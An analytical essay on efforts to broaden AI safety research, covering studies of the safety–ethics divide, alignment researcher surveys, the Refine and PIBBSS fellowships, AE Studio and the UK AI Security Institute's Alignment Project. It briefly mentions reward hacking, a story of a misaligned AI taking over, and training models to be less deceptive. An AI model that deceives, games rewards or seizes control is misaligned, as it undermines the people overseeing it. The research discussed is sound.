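AI safety would look more varied if it included AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies accountability and harms such as bias in systems already in use. Two studies examined how separate the fields are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

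Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links were within a community. The method produces some of this separation, because co-authors share papers and the papers determine their labels. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, since it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. All links between the two communities must therefore involve mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the network. That is a surprisingly large share for two fields that are said to be separate, although a single incidental keyword may be enough to make someone mixed.

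Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities, and concluded that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the network as a whole. Their data on distance are better evidence of a gap, which is real but not enormous. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

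In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field without engaging much, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked it.

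"Disengagement" may mean only that a paper never mentions the other field, not that researchers refuse to talk to each other. Most papers on speech recognition probably never discuss computer vision either. Comparing other pairs of neighbouring fields would show whether 95 per cent is unusual. The more useful finding is that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. If researchers in the two fields seldom read each other's work, one group may be stuck on a problem that the other has a method for.

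Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't recommend merging the communities, partly because separate ones can pursue independent lines of inquiry. This fits Gomez and Lazer's simulation, in which clusters of like-minded agents preserved more ideas. The same co-authorship data could therefore reflect either a harmful divide or a useful division of labour.

### What researchers believe

AE Studio ran two surveys in 2024, one for alignment researchers and one for effective altruists, and reports about 375 responses in total. Its *Survey for alignment researchers* describes an open, anonymous form that took 10 to 15 minutes, with a $40 donation to a safety organisation for each response. People chose whether to take part, so those with strong opinions about the field may be overrepresented.

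AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that researchers don't think the field is on track to solve alignment, and treats this as support for pursuing neglected approaches. The finding offers some support, since respondents also asked for more approaches in their written answers. But researchers who think the field is off track may want more people working on existing approaches rather than new ones. AE Studio also works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this interpretation.

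Respondents were also good at predicting how the community as a whole rated different research directions. This is evidence against one kind of groupthink, in which many people privately doubt the popular approaches, but not against mistakes that everyone sincerely shares.

Earlier interviews found plenty of disagreement among AI safety experts. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. When asked about the community's mistakes, interviewees mentioned too much theoretical argument, too little independent thought, and insularity, which other critics have also raised.

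McLean was surprised by how much opposition there was to the standard views. But the interviews can't show how common that opposition was, because McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion and background. The sample was also narrow in that everyone took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

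### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran the most direct attempt to produce new kinds of alignment researcher. Its Refine programme lasted from August to October 2022 and was for "conceptual" researchers, who work out what the problem is and what a solution might look like. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that no existing approach seemed sufficient, and that difficult scientific questions tend to yield to evidence from many angles. It blames the shortage of new approaches on three obstacles:

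- Newcomers learn from established researchers, and pick up their way of seeing the problem.
- People wrongly believe that they need to know all the previous literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.
- Anyone who starts alone gets almost no feedback.

Refine therefore replaced specialist supervisors with a generalist mentor who could criticise almost any approach. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people study alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing their faults and writing them up. Their preparatory reading consisted of posts by five well-known alignment researchers, so they started with some exposure to existing views.

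Conjecture selected people first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. Of the five it chose, four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, so none was British or American. But two were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and only one was relatively new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the programme, which covered stipends, travel and housing.

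The Refine programme aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Its organiser judged, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), that none of the five participants had met that goal. A few weeks after the programme ended, two were pursuing ideas that were not radically different from existing ones, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The participants had written about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme.

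This unusually frank assessment is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. None of the five participants succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent, and few people in any science develop a radically new agenda in three months. The organiser thought better selection and teaching would have helped, but had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. Conjecture planned no second cohort.

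### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, which now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, pairs researchers who study complex or intelligent behaviour in nature and society with mentors from AI safety. An ecologist or neuroscientist may already know something about how a system pursues goals without being designed to. The organisers say they are sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake and want a specific reason to think a field will help.

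PIBBSS reports that 20 fellows worked with 14 mentors for 12 weeks in its first fellowship, in summer 2022. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Blau's index of diversity for these seven categories is 0.82, out of a possible 0.86, so the programme brought in people with varied training. Each fellow received $3,000 a month, for a total of about $180,000 in stipends. Travel, accommodation, two retreats and staff cost extra.

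The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little about AI risk. The fellowship led to between three and five lasting collaborations. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered it at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. These results are favourable, but the organisers did most of the judging themselves.

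They also reported problems. By the end of the summer, fellows had produced too little that others could read, partly because academics gain more from a finished paper than from a quick forum post. Fellows who wanted to apply their knowledge to current AI systems often knew too little machine learning, and the programme didn't teach them enough. A biologist's insight about evolution may be relevant to how training shapes a model, but somebody has to turn it into a testable hypothesis about neural networks.

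Later fellowships took more senior people. PIBBSS says this led to more complete research in 2024, including advances in mechanistic interpretability that one mentor placed at about the 70th percentile for that area. Interpretability was already one of the largest areas of AI safety, so this work shows how a programme can widen the backgrounds of researchers more than the range of approaches. The fellows may still have brought unusual methods to a popular subject, which would not show up in a count of topics.

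By 2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni. PIBBSS (2026) mentions jobs at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard, as well as new safety organisations, but not how many people took each path. MATS, which mostly trains people in established approaches, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Comparing this with a matching figure for PIBBSS would be unfair, because a machine learning graduate who joins MATS has probably already chosen the field, while a neuroscientist who joins PIBBSS may reasonably take what they learned back to neuroscience.

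### The people neither programme reached

Refine and PIBBSS both had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment. Conjecture had advertised Refine on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. PIBBSS recruited well among philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, less well among biologists, and badly among people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and sociology.

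One proposed explanation is that people decide whether to work on AI safety while they are still students. Those who hear about it from an effective altruism group may think it requires mathematics or computer science. Students who already study these subjects, or switch to them early, continue, while a law or anthropology student concludes that they can't contribute and picks another cause. Careers advice that lists only existing technical approaches can reinforce this, because it offers nothing to someone whose skills might suit a new approach.

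If this is right, a fellowship for people with doctorates comes too late to fix most of the problem, and clearer advice for undergraduates might do more. But the explanation is based on one person's experience of student groups. Social scientists may instead know about the opportunities but not think their work would help, or expect AI safety work to damage their academic careers. Asking a few hundred politics and sociology students what they had heard, and why they had or hadn't applied, would help distinguish these explanations.

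PIBBSS has since widened its invitation to include linguistics, media studies and the humanities, as well as political theory, in its 2026 call. Applicants don't need a project in mind, because the organisers help them find a mentor and develop a proposal during the interviews. This lowers one barrier for outsiders, but it also gives people inside the field more influence over what the outsiders work on.

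### Widening the work instead of the workforce

AE Studio tries to widen the range of approaches mainly by looking for neglected ideas rather than by recruiting outsiders. It is a software and data science consultancy that pays for alignment research from its profits, and it had about 150 staff when it described its plans. It chooses ideas that seem creative, promising and plausible, and asks people in the field for suggestions. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes engineers working with theorists who need them, and estimates that about 15 people work on this full-time.

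One project, self-other overlap, trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly, in the hope of making it less deceptive. The team also looks for methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which companies would have a commercial reason to adopt. This focus makes a neglected idea more likely to spread, though it may exclude ideas that improve safety but reduce performance.

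AE Studio's method relies less on finding unusual people than Refine's did. If a theorist has an idea but can't write the code, an engineer with conventional training can write it. But someone still has to choose the ideas, and a "neglected" idea may have been overlooked or rightly rejected. A useful record would list every idea the team considered, why it picked some, and how those turned out, including the failures. Published papers contain only part of this information.

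The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million per project. The open call describes alignment problems in terms familiar to other disciplines, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Researchers can apply without leaving their university or first learning AI safety's vocabulary. InnoCentive's problem statements similarly used terms familiar to chemists and biologists, but InnoCentive could also specify what would count as a solution.

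Projects of this size usually take years, so it is too early to judge the results. The institute could already check how many of its grantees had worked on alignment before, and whether their proposals used methods nobody in the field was trying. If most of the money went to established alignment researchers, the programme may have increased the amount of work more than its variety.

### A comparison group

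None of these programmes had a comparison group. Some PIBBSS fellows would have entered AI safety anyway, and some of Refine's participants were already in it. Where alumni work therefore reflects both a programme's effect and its selection of motivated people.

The simplest remedy is a lottery among applicants who are good enough to admit. Suppose 80 people pass the interviews for 40 places. The organisers would pick 40 at random and follow all 80 for three years, including any who were not picked but entered the field another way. If half of those not picked ended up working on AI safety, 40 people in each group would be just enough to detect a rise to 80 per cent among those admitted. Finding enough applicants need not be an obstacle, since Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

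A programme that won't use a lottery could follow applicants who turned down a place for comparison, as a genomics summer school at the University of California, Los Angeles did. This is easier but less reliable, because people who decline may have better options or less interest in the field.

Neither design tests whether different backgrounds help. To test that, a funder would need to spend the same amount on three groups: researchers from distant fields, strong candidates with conventional training, and existing safety researchers paid to work on neglected approaches. Assessors who didn't know which group a project came from would judge whether its approach was new, whether it worked, and whether anyone else had made progress by using it.

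Radically new approaches are rare, so the funder would need many recruits to compare the groups. If 2 per cent of conventional recruits and 10 per cent of recruits from distant fields would produce one, reliably detecting the difference would take about 140 people in each group, or seven years of recruiting 20 people per group each year. A smaller study could give all three groups the same problems that researchers are stuck on, at the start and again after a year, to see whether the newcomers approach them differently at first and whether they still do after a year in the field.
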